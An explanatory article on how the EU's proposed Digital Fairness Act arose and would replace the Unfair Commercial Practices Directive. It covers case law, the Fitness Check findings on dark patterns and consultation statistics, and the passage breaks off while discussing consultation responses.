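# The Digital Fairness Act: How It Came About and Why It Would Replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

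## The directive being replaced, and what separates a directive from a regulation

The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is a proposal for a new EU law on how businesses may treat consumers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, put it forward on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the general EU law on the subject since 2005, move its substance into a regulation, and add new rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, have yet to agree on it, and the directive remains in force in the meantime.

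### Origin and scope of the directive

Before 2005 each member state had its own law on misleading and aggressive selling. A 1984 directive set a minimum standard for misleading advertising but left states free to demand more, so national rules differed widely. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) states in its recitals (the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law) that these differences created extra costs for businesses that wanted to advertise across borders, and left them unsure which national rules applied and consumers unsure of their rights. The directive, dated 11 May 2005, was meant to replace the differing national principles with a single set. Member states had until 12 June 2007 to write it into national law and until 12 December 2007 to start applying it.

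The directive has a wide scope. A "trader" is any person or company acting for business purposes towards a consumer, or anyone acting on a trader's behalf. A "commercial practice" is anything a trader does, omits or communicates in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, before, during or after the sale. Debt collection can therefore fall under the directive, as can obstructing a customer who wants to leave. The European Commission (2016) cited a telecoms company that Italy's competition authority had fined for delaying customers who were switching to another provider, in guidance it replaced in 2021. The directive also applies to traders outside the EU when they target consumers inside it.

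The directive protects only the economic interests of consumers. It does not cover dealings between businesses or national rules on health and safety or on taste and decency. It also does not affect contract law, so a finding that a practice was unfair does not by itself void the resulting contract. Where a more specific EU law regulates some aspect of a practice, that law takes precedence, so the Commission describes the UCPD as a general safety net.

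### How the directive tests a practice

The articles run from general to specific. They are easier to apply in reverse order, because a practice on the blacklist needs no further examination.

The blacklist, Annex I, lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority that relies on it has to prove the facts described in the entry, but not that the practice would have changed an average consumer's decision. The entries are fairly concrete, such as running a pyramid scheme, falsely claiming that a product cures an illness, or urging children in an advertisement to buy something or to pester their parents for it. According to the 2005 recitals, the list's purpose is legal certainty, and it is closed. Any practice not on it requires a case-by-case assessment.

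That assessment usually begins with the rules on misleading practices in Articles 6 and 7 of the consolidated *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*. Under Article 6, a trader misleads by action if the information is false, or if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every statement is correct. The deception must concern one of the matters listed in the article, such as the product's main characteristics, its price or the consumer's legal rights. It must also cause, or be likely to cause, the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. The term covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, whether to pay, whether to keep the product and whether to use a contractual right, including decisions not to act.

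Under Article 7, a trader misleads by omission when it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or hides it, words it unclearly or supplies it too late. How much a trader must disclose depends on the context and the medium, since a small banner has less room than a web page. When a trader makes an "invitation to purchase", meaning a communication with enough information about the product and its price for the consumer to buy, certain items count as material, including the total price with taxes and delivery charges, the trader's identity and any right of withdrawal.

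Under Articles 8 and 9, a practice is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer. A court considers factors such as the timing and persistence of the conduct, abusive language, the exploitation of a personal misfortune, and disproportionate obstacles to cancelling a contract or changing supplier.

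The general clause in Article 5(2) comes last and covers practices that the more specific rules do not reach. It prohibits a practice only if two conditions are met. First, the practice must be contrary to professional diligence, which is the skill and care that one may reasonably expect from a trader by the standards of honest market practice or good faith in that field. Second, it must materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or be likely to. Material distortion means appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that he decides differently. The clause allows authorities to apply the 2005 directive to selling methods that nobody had thought of at the time. It is also the least predictable part of the directive, since someone has to establish what honest practice is in a new line of business.

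Every stage after the blacklist uses the average consumer, a legal construct described in the recitals as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. Judges and authorities use their own judgement, guided by the case law, to determine how this consumer would typically react; the recitals state expressly that the test is not statistical. Two adjustments protect weaker groups. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the test uses the average member of that group. It does the same if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, provided that the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

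### A worked example: "only two left"

Suppose an online shop displays "only two left" beside a pair of headphones when it has 400 pairs in its warehouse. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law, reports that 66% of consumers had been shown claims that a product was low in stock or in high demand. The figure does not separate true claims from false ones.

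Two entries on the blacklist come close to covering the "only two left" message. Point 7 covers a false statement that a product will be available only for a very limited time, made to force an immediate decision. An authority could argue that "only two left" amounts to the same message, because a buyer will understand that the headphones may be gone by the evening. The shop would answer that it gave a quantity and no time. Point 18 covers materially inaccurate information about the possibility of finding the product, but only where the trader intends the consumer to buy on worse than normal market conditions. If the headphones cost the same as everywhere else, that entry does not apply.

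The authority does not need to show that point 7 applies, because Article 6 covers false information about a product's availability and quantity, and the notice is false on both. The authority must also consider the effect on the average consumer. A shopper who believes that only two pairs are left has a reason to buy now without comparing prices elsewhere, and buying at once is a transactional decision. The notice is therefore very likely a misleading action. The authority does not have to show that any customer lost money or that the shop acted intentionally. It can order the shop to produce evidence for its claim, presumably stock records, and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the shop produces nothing.

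The rules on aggressive practices are a poor fit. The notice puts some pressure on the shopper, but a shop with many competitors has no obvious position of power over him. An invented stock figure would probably also breach the general clause, but there is no need to test it against that clause once Article 6 applies.

A harder case is a notice that is literally true. *Urgency and price reduction claims* (2023), a note to online businesses from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the example of "Only 5 left" on a product for which new stock is already on its way. The number is correct but has no bearing on any order the customer may place, and the CMA considered that such a claim may mislead. The CMA was then still enforcing national rules derived from the same directive. Under the directive itself, this would be a case for the second limb of Article 6, which covers presentation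 that deceives even though the facts are correct.

### Maximum harmonisation

Many EU consumer laws set a minimum level of protection and allow member states to exceed it. The UCPD is a maximum harmonisation measure, so within the area it covers, a member state may provide neither less protection nor more. The leading case came from Belgium, where a 1991 law prohibited, with a fixed set of exceptions, "combined offers", in which a customer who buys one thing receives another product or benefit with it.

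Two disputes reached the commercial court in Antwerp in early 2007. Total Belgium gave its loyalty card holders three weeks of free breakdown assistance whenever they bought at least 25 litres of petrol for a car, and VTB, which sold breakdown assistance, sued to stop the offer. In the other dispute, a lingerie shop owner objected to a voucher in the weekly magazine *Flair* for 15% to 25% off at some other lingerie shops. Both claimants relied on the Belgian prohibition. The Antwerp court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the directive allowed such a rule.

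The Belgian government argued that combined offers were not commercial practices in the directive's sense, since the Commission had treated them separately in a proposal on sales promotions, which it withdrew only in 2006. France argued that the directive obliged states to prohibit unfair practices but did not stop them from prohibiting others to protect consumers better. The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *VTB-VAB v Total Belgium and Galatea v Sanoma* (2009). A combined offer is clearly part of a company's sales strategy and therefore a commercial practice. And because the directive fully harmonises the field, states may not adopt stricter rules, "even in order to achieve a higher level of consumer protection". Combined offers were not among the 31 practices on the blacklist, so a national court had to assess each one on its facts. The exceptions in the Belgian law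 did not make it compatible with the directive, because a fixed list of exceptions cannot replace case-by-case assessment.

No national parliament can therefore add an entry to the blacklist. A government that wants to ban a new sales trick outright to protect consumers' economic interests generally has to wait for an amendment at EU level. The European Commission listed other national rules that failed for the same reason, including a general ban on sales with bonuses and a requirement that every advertised price reduction state a reference price and the duration of the promotion. Whether a national rule conflicts with the directive also depends on the rule's purpose. The Court left alone a provision that required shops to close one day a week because it did not pursue consumer protection, and a national ban on selling at a loss conflicts with the directive only to the extent that it aims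 to protect consumers.

Member states may set stricter rules for financial services and immovable property, which have been exempt from the start on the ground that they are complex and carry serious inherent risks. In 2013, the Belgian rules on combined offers came before the Court of Justice again. Citroën had advertised six months of free comprehensive insurance with the purchase of a car, and a federation of insurance intermediaries challenged the campaign. This time the offer included a financial service, so the Court allowed the Belgian prohibition to stand. According to a commentary from Maastricht University, the EU legislator had wanted to leave such conditions to the member states.

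Since 2019 states have also been free to adopt stricter rules against aggressive or misleading selling during unsolicited home visits and during excursions that traders organise to sell products. Elderly people are frequent targets of both. A state may, for instance, limit the hours for such visits, or ban them where a resident has put up a sign refusing them. The rules must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and they should not prohibit these sales channels altogether.

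### The amendments of 2019 and 2024

The European Union made the change on doorstep selling in Directive 2019/2161, often known as the Modernisation Directive, which member states were to apply from 28 May 2022. The same directive added four internet-related practices to the blacklist, bringing the total to 35. Traders may not show search results without disclosing paid advertisements and paid rankings, or resell event tickets they bought by using software to get round purchase limits. They also may not claim that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check, or submit or commission fake reviews.

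The change to penalties was at least as important. Until then the directive had required only that national penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which left the amounts entirely to each state. The Modernisation Directive added criteria for setting penalties, such as the gravity and duration of the infringement and the trader's profit from it. It also required that the maximum fine in coordinated actions by national authorities against cross-border infringements be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover information is not available.

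The 4% is the lowest maximum fine a state may set, and traders are not automatically fined that much. For purely domestic cases, the directive prescribes no figure, although some states have chosen to apply the same limits.

Directive 2024/825, adopted by the European Union on 28 February 2024, added twelve practices concerning environmental claims and the durability of goods to the UCPD's list of banned practices, bringing the total to 47. They include making general environmental claims without being able to demonstrate recognised excellent performance, and claiming that a product is climate-neutral based on offsetting emissions elsewhere. Others concern the lifespan of products, such as presenting a good as repairable when it is not, or inducing customers to replace printer cartridges before they are empty. The directive did not change the UCPD's rules on penalties. Member states were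 to apply the new entries from 27 September 2026, about six weeks before the Commission proposed to repeal the UCPD.

### Directives, regulations and private companies

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union defines both instruments. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets them choose the form and methods. A regulation is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state, so it takes effect as law without any national act.

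Member states therefore have to transpose a directive, which means writing its content into national law. They may copy the text word for word into a new statute or spread it over several existing ones, but transposition can still leave national law in conflict with the directive. Belgium passed its transposing law for the UCPD on 5 June 2007, a week before the deadline, but kept its prohibition of combined offers, which the 2009 judgment established was incompatible with the directive.

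Delay is the more ordinary problem. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2024) reports that only five member states had notified complete legislation for the Modernisation Directive by the deadline of 28 November 2021. In January 2022 the Commission opened infringement procedures against the other 22. The last state reported complete transposition on 29 May 2024, two years and a day after the rules should have applied everywhere. States could copy most provisions more or less verbatim. The articles on penalties and consumer compensation caused the most recurrent difficulties, because states often had to change several national laws at once.

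Article 21 of the UCPD addresses the directive to the member states. They have a duty to the EU to put the required content into national law, and traders must obey that national law. The provision on penalties likewise requires states to punish infringements of the "national provisions adopted pursuant to this Directive".

The Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that when a state fails to pass the national law a directive requires, the directive can still give a person rights against the state, which should not profit from its own failure. But a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. Helen Marshall, who brought the case over unequal retirement ages, won because her employer, a British health authority, was a public body.

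In 1989 Paola Faccini Dori, an Italian consumer, signed up for an English correspondence course near Milan's central station and changed her mind a few days later. A 1985 directive gave consumers at least seven days to cancel such contracts, but Italy had not transposed it in time. The Court held in 1994 that she could not invoke the directive against the private company demanding payment. It reasoned that a different ruling would let the Community use directives to impose obligations on individuals with immediate effect, a power the treaty gave it only where it could adopt regulations.

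The Court has softened the rule in two ways. National courts must interpret domestic law, as far as possible, to achieve the directive's result. And a person who suffers loss because a state failed to transpose a directive may, under certain conditions, claim compensation from that state. Neither makes the directive itself impose duties on a company. In the summer of 2022, an authority in a country that had not yet transposed the Modernisation Directive could not have prosecuted a seller of fake reviews under the new blacklist entry. It would have had to rely on the older national provisions on misleading practices and prove the effect on the average consumer.

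A regulation binds companies directly. If Parliament and Council adopt the proposal, a shop that displays an invented stock figure would breach the EU regulation itself, and courts in Lisbon and Tallinn would apply the same articles. They could still interpret an open term like "professional diligence" differently until the Court of Justice ruled on it. The European Commission expects the regulation to replace the 27 national regimes that transpose the directive, and it regards directly applicable rules as a legal precondition for centralising enforcement at EU level in specific cases.

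## What the Commission's review of consumer law found, 2017 to 2024

The Commission evaluated the UCPD in two "Fitness Checks", its name for joint evaluations of several related laws. In May 2017 it judged the directive's rules adequate for online markets, but in October 2024 it judged them not effective enough there. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* describes the new regulation as building on the 2024 result.

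### The 2017 Fitness Check

The European Commission's *Report of the Fitness Check* (2017) covers six directives on consumer and marketing law, including the UCPD and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. Under the 1993 directive, an unfair term in a trader's standard contract does not bind the consumer.

Compliance had hardly improved by 2016, when about as many consumers reported infringements as in 2008. The Commission still considered this a positive result overall, because a single online infringement can now harm people in many countries at once. That is a generous reading, given that the UCPD had applied for almost the whole period.

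The Commission nevertheless concluded that the rules themselves were "overall fit for purpose", online as well as offline. They consist mostly of principles and do not distinguish between a shop and a website, so authorities had been able to use them against new practices. In December 2013, after many complaints about children accidentally buying things in "free" games, national authorities and the Commission asked Apple, Google and the games industry's European federation for solutions. The industry changed its practices across the EU. National authorities had also carried out "sweeps", coordinated checks of websites, since 2007, and according to the Commission each one significantly reduced infringements. Interviews and a consumer summit in October 2016 produced no evidence that the rules were unfit for the digital age, except that the directive on sales and guarantees did not cover defective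 digital content.

The Commission considered insufficient enforcement the main obstacle. Consumers also knew too little about their rights and had few ways to obtain redress. Penalties were very low in some countries. Italy's competition authority, for example, fined Volkswagen €5 million, the maximum available, for breaking the law on unfair practices by selling diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

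Several stakeholders proposed additions to the blacklist, but their ideas varied so much that the Commission saw no clear candidate. The Commission also did not find the rules expensive to follow. Some 960,000 businesses in five sectors spent an estimated €278 million a year, or about 0.024% of their turnover, on checking and adjusting their marketing and standard terms. While 71% of traders agreed that compliance was easy in their own country, only 55% of those trading across borders found it easy in other EU countries.

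The Commission therefore recommended better information, simpler rules where justified, and targeted amendments to strengthen enforcement and redress. It proposed the amendments in April 2018 as part of the New Deal for Consumers. The 2019 directive originated in that package, according to the Commission's *Modernisation Directive* page.

### How the Commission gathered evidence on digital fairness

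On 13 November 2020 the Commission published its consumer policy strategy, the New Consumer Agenda, in which it said it would examine whether further legislation or other action was needed to ensure equal fairness online and offline. The Commission began the second Fitness Check in May 2022, the month member states were due to start applying the Modernisation Directive, so the review began before there was any experience of the amended rules.

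This time the Commission examined only three directives, over the period 2017 to 2023. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check of EU consumer law* (2024), these were the UCPD, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive and the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD), which covers information duties and the right to withdraw from a contract. Together they form the core of the consumer rules most traders must follow.

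The evidence came from several sources, some of which deserve more weight than others. The call for evidence ran from 17 May to 14 June 2022 and the public consultation from 28 November 2022 to 20 February 2023, according to *Fitness Check of EU Consumer Law on Digital Fairness*, a page on a private website that collects documents on the subject. Anyone could answer the consultation, so its respondents were people and organisations with a reason to take part. A separate survey asked consumers about their own experiences online, and the Commission also sent a targeted questionnaire to organisations. CCIA Europe's *Targeted consultation on digital fairness* (2023), a technology trade association's reply, shows that the questionnaire also covered the Modernisation Directive and that the Commission promised to keep cost data confidential.

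The European Commission's *Study to support the fitness check of EU consumer law* (2024), carried out by an outside contractor, was used for both the Fitness Check and the Commission's report on the Modernisation Directive. Interest groups also supplied material. BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer organisations, commissioned a survey in eight countries to inform the review and published it as *Consumer survey results on the fairness of the online environment* (2023).

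The Commission also drew on an earlier piece of research, the European Commission's *Behavioral Study of Unfair Commercial Practices in the Digital Environment* (2022), which looked at how common dark patterns and manipulative personalisation were and what effect they had. To find out how common they were, the researchers used mystery shopping, which means going through a website or app as a customer would and recording what one meets. The European Commission reported that 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers contained at least one dark pattern. The five most frequent were:

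- hidden information or a false hierarchy, where the design makes one option far more prominent than another
- preselection, where the trader has already ticked a box
- nagging, or repeating a request that the user has declined
- difficult cancellation
- forced registration

The 97% became the best-known number in the debate. Its advantage is that it does not depend on what consumers remember or suspect. But a site needs only one dark pattern, however minor, to be included, so a pre-ticked box counts as much as a fake countdown. The figure also does not show how many purchases the designs changed or how many of the designs were illegal.

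Much also depends on how dark patterns are defined. The Fitness Check defines them as commercial practices, built into the structure, design or functions of an interface, that can influence consumers to take decisions they would not otherwise have taken. One of its examples is presenting choices "in a non-neutral manner". Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, objects that the term is not clearly defined. The objection has some merit in borderline cases. A fake countdown timer is clearly a dark pattern, but two trained observers could easily disagree about whether a coloured button is neutral.

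A sweep by national authorities found a much lower rate of dark patterns than the behavioural study did. The authorities looked for only three categories, and EUbusiness reports that they found at least one in 27 of the 102 apps they checked, or about 26%. They also found 70 websites that hid important information or made it hard to see, such as delivery costs or the existence of a cheaper option. On 23 sites the purpose was to manoeuvre people into a subscription. The two results do not contradict each other, because the authorities searched for fewer things and did not confine themselves to the most popular sites.

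### How common consumers found the problems

Most of the other figures come from asking people. Freshfields took the figures on dark patterns from the full Fitness Check report. Those on subscriptions, addictive design and personalisation are in the Commission's questions and answers of 3 October 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted.

| What consumers reported | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
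| Offer said to be available only for a limited time | 61% | Consumer survey |
| Repeated requests to make the same decision | 48% | Consumer survey |
| Messages casting doubt on a choice already made | 42% | Consumer survey |
| Preselected options that favoured the company and were hard to change | 37% | Consumer survey |
| Price rose during the purchase | 32% | Consumer survey |
| Website or app made cancelling a subscription very difficult | 40% | Consumer survey |
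| Free trial often extended automatically into a paid subscription | 29% | Consumer survey |
| Spent more time or money than intended because of features such as autoplay | 31% | Consumer survey |
| Impression that a company knew of their vulnerabilities and used them commercially | 37% | Consumer survey |
| Confused by dark patterns on websites | 89% | Public consultation |
| Felt pressured to buy by wording or design | 76% | Public consultation |

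The public consultation produced far higher numbers than the survey, as expected when respondents select themselves. The same thing seems to have happened with subscriptions. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 7* reports that 69% of consumers found cancelling technically difficult, 55% met mechanisms they thought traders used deliberately to prevent it, and 54% received no confirmation. It attributes the 40% in the table to a different survey. The Commission assigns the 40% to its own consumer survey, so the 69% probably comes from the consultation. The 40% is therefore the safer estimate of how many Europeans have trouble cancelling.

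The survey answers are more reliable about things people could observe for themselves. A customer can tell whether an app asked her the same question four times or a free trial turned into a monthly charge, but not whether a shop's stock figure was true. The 37% who believed that a company had exploited their vulnerabilities were also reporting what the Commission itself called an "impression". In a later EU survey, summarised in Ipsos' *The Digital Fairness Act*, 41% of online shoppers said they had encountered false scarcity claims within twelve months, but they had no way to check the stock either.

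DIGITALEUROPE (2025), another technology trade association with an obvious interest in the outcome, complained that some of the Fitness Check's questions leaned towards regulation from the start. But the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an independent body within the Commission that reviews its evaluations, raised a related concern. It noted that the quantitative analysis rested mainly on opinions, and that the report should therefore not suggest its evidence was robust. According to Freshfields, the Commission answered that its main conclusions reflected points on which the sources agreed and were consistent with earlier evaluations. The published summary includes a warning about the limitations and uncertainties of the evidence.

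### The estimate of €7.9 billion

The Commission estimated the harm to EU consumers from problems in the digital environment at €7.9 billion a year, with the highest losses among younger people. This is about €17.50 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants.

The estimate starts from survey answers. According to the law firm Wiggin (2024), summarising the Scrutiny Board's opinion, it equates problems that consumers perceived with rates of complaint. If a respondent believed that a website had misled them, the calculation treated this as an incident, although nobody had checked what the website had done. The Board considered this a limited basis. If people tend to blame the trader for purchases they regret, that would push the total up.

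Other features of the method lower the estimate. The European Commission noted in its 2025 call for evidence on the new law that the €7.9 billion covers only financial harm, not lost time or other non-financial harm. This omission is large for addictive design, where time is most of what people lose. The Commission calls the estimate conservative, and it may well be, but some errors raise it while others lower it, and no independent measurement shows which are larger.

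The Commission estimated that complying with the three directives costs businesses across the EU between €511 million and €737.3 million a year. Only 10 to 18% of traders, depending on the activity, reported high costs. The Scrutiny Board had doubts about this estimate as well, because digital businesses differ so much in size and type.

The Commission's press release compared the two amounts and pointed out that compliance costs much less than the harm. This comparison is of limited use for deciding on a new law, because the €7.9 billion is the harm that remains under the present rules and the other amount is the cost of complying with them. Judging a new law would require knowing how much of that harm it would prevent and how much it would add to the costs, which a review of existing legislation could not establish.

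### Sound principles, uncertain application

The Commission graded the three directives on five criteria. "EU added value", meaning what EU rules achieve beyond what member states could manage alone, was "positive". Relevance, efficiency and coherence were "positive with limitations". Effectiveness received the lowest grade, "limited".

The Commission wanted to keep the general principles because it considered rules that do not depend on a particular technology a necessary part of the law on digital markets. But these principles are too broad to apply effectively to online practices, and designers cannot derive concrete decisions about an interface from them. For example, a company cannot work out how visible its "cancel" button must be from a ban on conduct "contrary to professional diligence".

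The blacklist offers more certainty but covers only a few dark patterns, and none of its entries mentions digital interfaces. The rules on aggressive practices might cover others, such as persistent prompts, but authorities have hardly ever tried to use the rules that way.

A more basic doubt is whether the UCPD's general rules cover addictive design at all. Outside the blacklist, the directive applies only where a practice affects a transactional decision. In its 2021 guidance, which is not binding, the Commission took the view that continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling, is such a decision. Wiggin notes that the directive's text does not expressly include this and that national rulings have diverged. If a court rejected the Commission's interpretation, the general rules would not cover autoplay that kept a teenager watching until two in the morning, unless it also led to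 some other transactional decision.

This uncertainty also discourages enforcement. An authority or consumer organisation that tests the law on a new practice takes a considerable risk and must prove its case against a company that knows far more about its own software. Few cases reach the courts, so the meaning of the law stays unclear. Honest traders cannot be sure that they have done enough, and they compete with others who have done less. The Commission described the law as "largely underused". It also found cross-border enforcement inadequate and was already considering a reform of the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation, under which national authorities act together.

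### Where national rules diverge

Third, the Commission found that national rules were beginning to diverge. Maximum harmonisation does not stop member states from adopting different rules outside the area a directive covers, and even within that area their courts can interpret an open-ended term differently.

The directives contain no express rules on several matters, including the automatic renewal of subscriptions, renewal reminders, and the conversion of free trials into paid subscriptions, so these are left to national law. The *Digital Fairness Act Series* on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that Germany requires a clearly visible cancellation button that works without an account and ends the contract within a few clicks. In France and the Netherlands, consumers must be able to cancel through the same channel they used to subscribe. ECC-Net, the network of centres that advise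 consumers on cross-border purchases, also lists France among the countries that require a button. Under the French "Châtel law", traders must notify customers before a contract renews. A streaming service with subscribers in all three countries therefore has to build different cancellation pages or give everyone the strictest version.

Influencer marketing shows the other kind of divergence. The UCPD requires traders throughout the EU to make advertising recognisable, but Freshfields' *Digital Fairness Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 4* reports that courts, authorities and national guidelines disagree about which words an influencer must use and how prominent those words must be. France has passed a law specifically on influencers, which Hogan Lovells' *The Digital Fairness Act* cites as an example of national attempts that have had limited success in dealing with these problems.

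These differences are real, but the Commission referred only to a "risk" of fragmentation in specific areas and did not estimate how much the differences cost traders. It later used this finding as one of its arguments for choosing a regulation.

### Missing law or poor enforcement

The association CCIA, whose European branch had answered the targeted questionnaire, drew the opposite conclusion from the review. In *Consumer Protection* (2024), a statement issued the day after the review was published, it argued that new rules would close none of the gaps unless authorities properly enforced existing rules. It pointed out that dark patterns already fall under consumer law, data protection law and the rules on online intermediaries. It also argued that giving the network of national authorities more powers would bring results sooner than legislation.

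In its 2017 evaluation, the Commission named enforcement as the main obstacle and credited the sweeps with reducing infringements under the existing rules. The 2024 evaluation did not show that compliance had worsened since then. According to Wiggin, the Scrutiny Board pointed out that a lack of monitoring made it difficult to compare compliance with 2017 levels. The verdict therefore changed more because the Commission reassessed the law than because traders' compliance had measurably declined.

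The timing also favours CCIA's argument, because the European Commission judged the rules before two major reforms had had time to work. Its 2024 report on the Modernisation Directive covered at most two years of application, with few formal enforcement decisions and no judgment from the Court of Justice. According to the Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)258* (2024), the contractor collected the data for the supporting study before the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, began to apply.

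Consumer organisations dispute that enforcement alone would be enough. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) says the newer digital laws are limited in scope, which leaves the UCPD to cover everything else. The DSA's ban on dark patterns, for example, binds online platforms but not an ordinary web shop. *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the German government's expert council on consumer affairs (SVRV), likewise treats the 2024 findings as evidence of gaps in protection. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, argues that rules aimed at individual decisions cannot adequately deal with infinite scrolling and autoplay, because these features wear people down over time.

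Each explanation fits some practices better than others. A shop that invents a stock figure is very likely breaking the law today, and if such notices remain common, the cause is poor enforcement. Better enforcement would achieve little against clearly announced free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, because no current rule specifically addresses them, or against endless feeds, which the current rules may not cover. Repeated prompts fall somewhere in between, because the rules on aggressive practices might cover them but no settled case law confirms it. The survey did not separate legal practices from illegal ones, so neither the percentages nor the €7.9 billion shows how much of the problem falls into each group.

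The Commission did not choose between the two remedies in October 2024, and its Fitness Check made no recommendation on the form or content of future action. The legislative options Freshfields lists include new blacklist entries on urgency and scarcity claims, ambiguous wording of choices, emotional pressure, and charges added at the end of a booking. In 2017 the Commission had seen no clear candidate for the blacklist. The 2024 options also included measures that needed no new law, such as updated guidance, automated tools for investigators and a European database of dark patterns.

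## How the proposal was prepared, September 2024 to November 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asked Michael McGrath to prepare a Digital Fairness Act on 17 September 2024. McGrath was her nominee for the post covering consumer protection, and the request was in his mission letter, which sets out what the president expects of an incoming commissioner. According to the European Commission's summary, the letter covered dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design and online profiling, above all where traders profit from consumers' vulnerabilities. The Commission published the evaluation behind the Act, the second Fitness Check, on 3 October.

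The European Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, dated July 2025, puts the events in a different order, with President von der Leyen assigning the task after the results of the Fitness Check. Both accounts can be right, since her staff presumably knew the results before they were published. But the Fitness Check had not recommended a new law, so the choice to legislate was political, and von der Leyen made it before the public could read the evidence.

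Parliament had already called on the Commission, in a resolution of 12 December 2023, to propose legislation against addictive design and to close gaps in the rules on dark patterns, according to the European Parliament's page on the file. Such resolutions do not bind the Commission, but they show what a majority in Parliament is likely to support, and the proposal needs Parliament's agreement to become law. Parliament adopted two more, on commercial practices in the internal market on 8 May 2025 and on the protection of minors online on 26 November 2025. Between them, the three resolutions also covered targeted advertising, influencer marketing, in-app currencies and loot boxes, which are randomised prizes that players pay for.

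### The plan and its timetable

On 17 July 2025, the Commission published its call for evidence, a short outline of a planned law on which anyone may comment. It covered seven topics, up from four in the mission letter. The three new topics were features of digital products such as video games, the presentation of prices, and digital contracts. The topic of prices included "drip pricing", where compulsory charges appear one after another during a purchase. The topic of contracts included difficult cancellation, automatic renewal and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, on which the Fitness Check had found no specific EU rules. Video games may have been added because of Parliament, which had adopted its second resolution ten weeks earlier.

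The Commission also promised to look for savings. It would examine whether traders had to repeat all the mandatory information each time the same customer made a purchase, since someone who buys ten items in the same game in one evening may receive it ten times. It would also reconsider the right to withdraw from certain subscriptions. From then on the DFA was part of the Commission's programme to simplify EU law as well as a consumer protection measure, and its opponents would argue that it could not be both.

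The planned date for the proposal slipped several times. In *Digital Fairness Act Newsletter*, Tamim gave the target as early 2026 in February 2025 and as mid-2026 a month later. The call for evidence gave the third quarter of 2026. In October 2025, the Commission moved the proposal to the fourth quarter in its 2026 work programme, and it kept to that date.

The work programme committed the whole Commission to proposing the law, which had until then been an assignment to one commissioner. The 2030 Consumer Agenda of 19 November 2025, the Commission's plan for consumer policy over the following five years, also announced the law.

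### Who answered the consultation

The public consultation ran for 14 weeks, from 17 July to 24 October 2025, and drew 3,341 responses. The call for evidence received another 4,325. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a summary dated 19 December, analyses only the consultation responses.

The Commission discarded 14 responses that were duplicates or came from people who had not accepted the privacy statement. It then set aside 1,594 consumer responses that seemed to belong to a single campaign. All of them supported new binding rules on the same five topics and expressed no opinion on the others. That left 1,733 responses for the main analysis, including 1,289 (74%) from individual consumers. Business associations sent 144 and large companies 85. Smaller companies, non-governmental organisations and research institutions each sent a little over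 50.

| Topic | New binding rules | More effective enforcement | No action | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns | 72% | 31% | 6% | 3% |
| Addictive design | 70% | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| Features of digital products such as video games | 70% | 25% | 4% | 11% |
| Unfair personalisation | 70% | 27% | 8% | 5% |
| Influencer marketing | 68% | 29% | 6% | 7% |
| Price-related marketing | 25% | 22% | 7% | 54% |
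| Digital contracts | 27% | 23% | 7% | 52% |
| Consumer protection online in general | 24% | 22% | 8% | 52% |

Respondents could tick several answers. Someone who wanted both new rules and better enforcement appears in both columns, so the table does not show how many people preferred enforcement to legislation.

The drop in support between influencer marketing and pricing is suspicious, because the five topics with about 70% support are the five on which the campaign had asked for binding rules. On every other topic, more than half of the main group had no opinion. Of the consumers in the main group, 38% lived in the Netherlands, which has about 4% of the EU's population, and 64% of the campaign responses were also Dutch. The Commission's filter probably missed some people whom the campaign had mobilised. The low figures for prices and contracts therefore do not show that people were content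 with the current rules. Among those who had an opinion on either topic, slightly more than half wanted new binding rules.

The Commission warned that answers from a self-selected group reveal little about Europeans in general, and this would be true even without the campaign. The differences between types of respondent are more useful. The Commission asked respondents who wanted some kind of EU action on dark patterns which designs required it. At least 82% of these consumers chose each design on the list. Depending on the design, support ranged from 60% to 93% among consumer organisations, 32% to 73% among smaller companies and 14% to 22% among large companies. The samples were small, and 14% of the large companies amounts to seven firms.

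Influencer marketing divided them much less. Among companies that wanted EU action on it, each proposed measure had the support of 45% to 82% of the large ones and 64% to 93% of the smaller ones. Companies that already label their advertising have little to lose from such rules and compete with others that do not. Businesses were keener on simplification than on anything else in the questionnaire, although each suggested measure was chosen by fewer than half of the large companies.

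Many consumers used the open questions to raise a subject that was not on the Commission's list. They wanted to keep access to video games and software they had bought, even after the publisher ended support.

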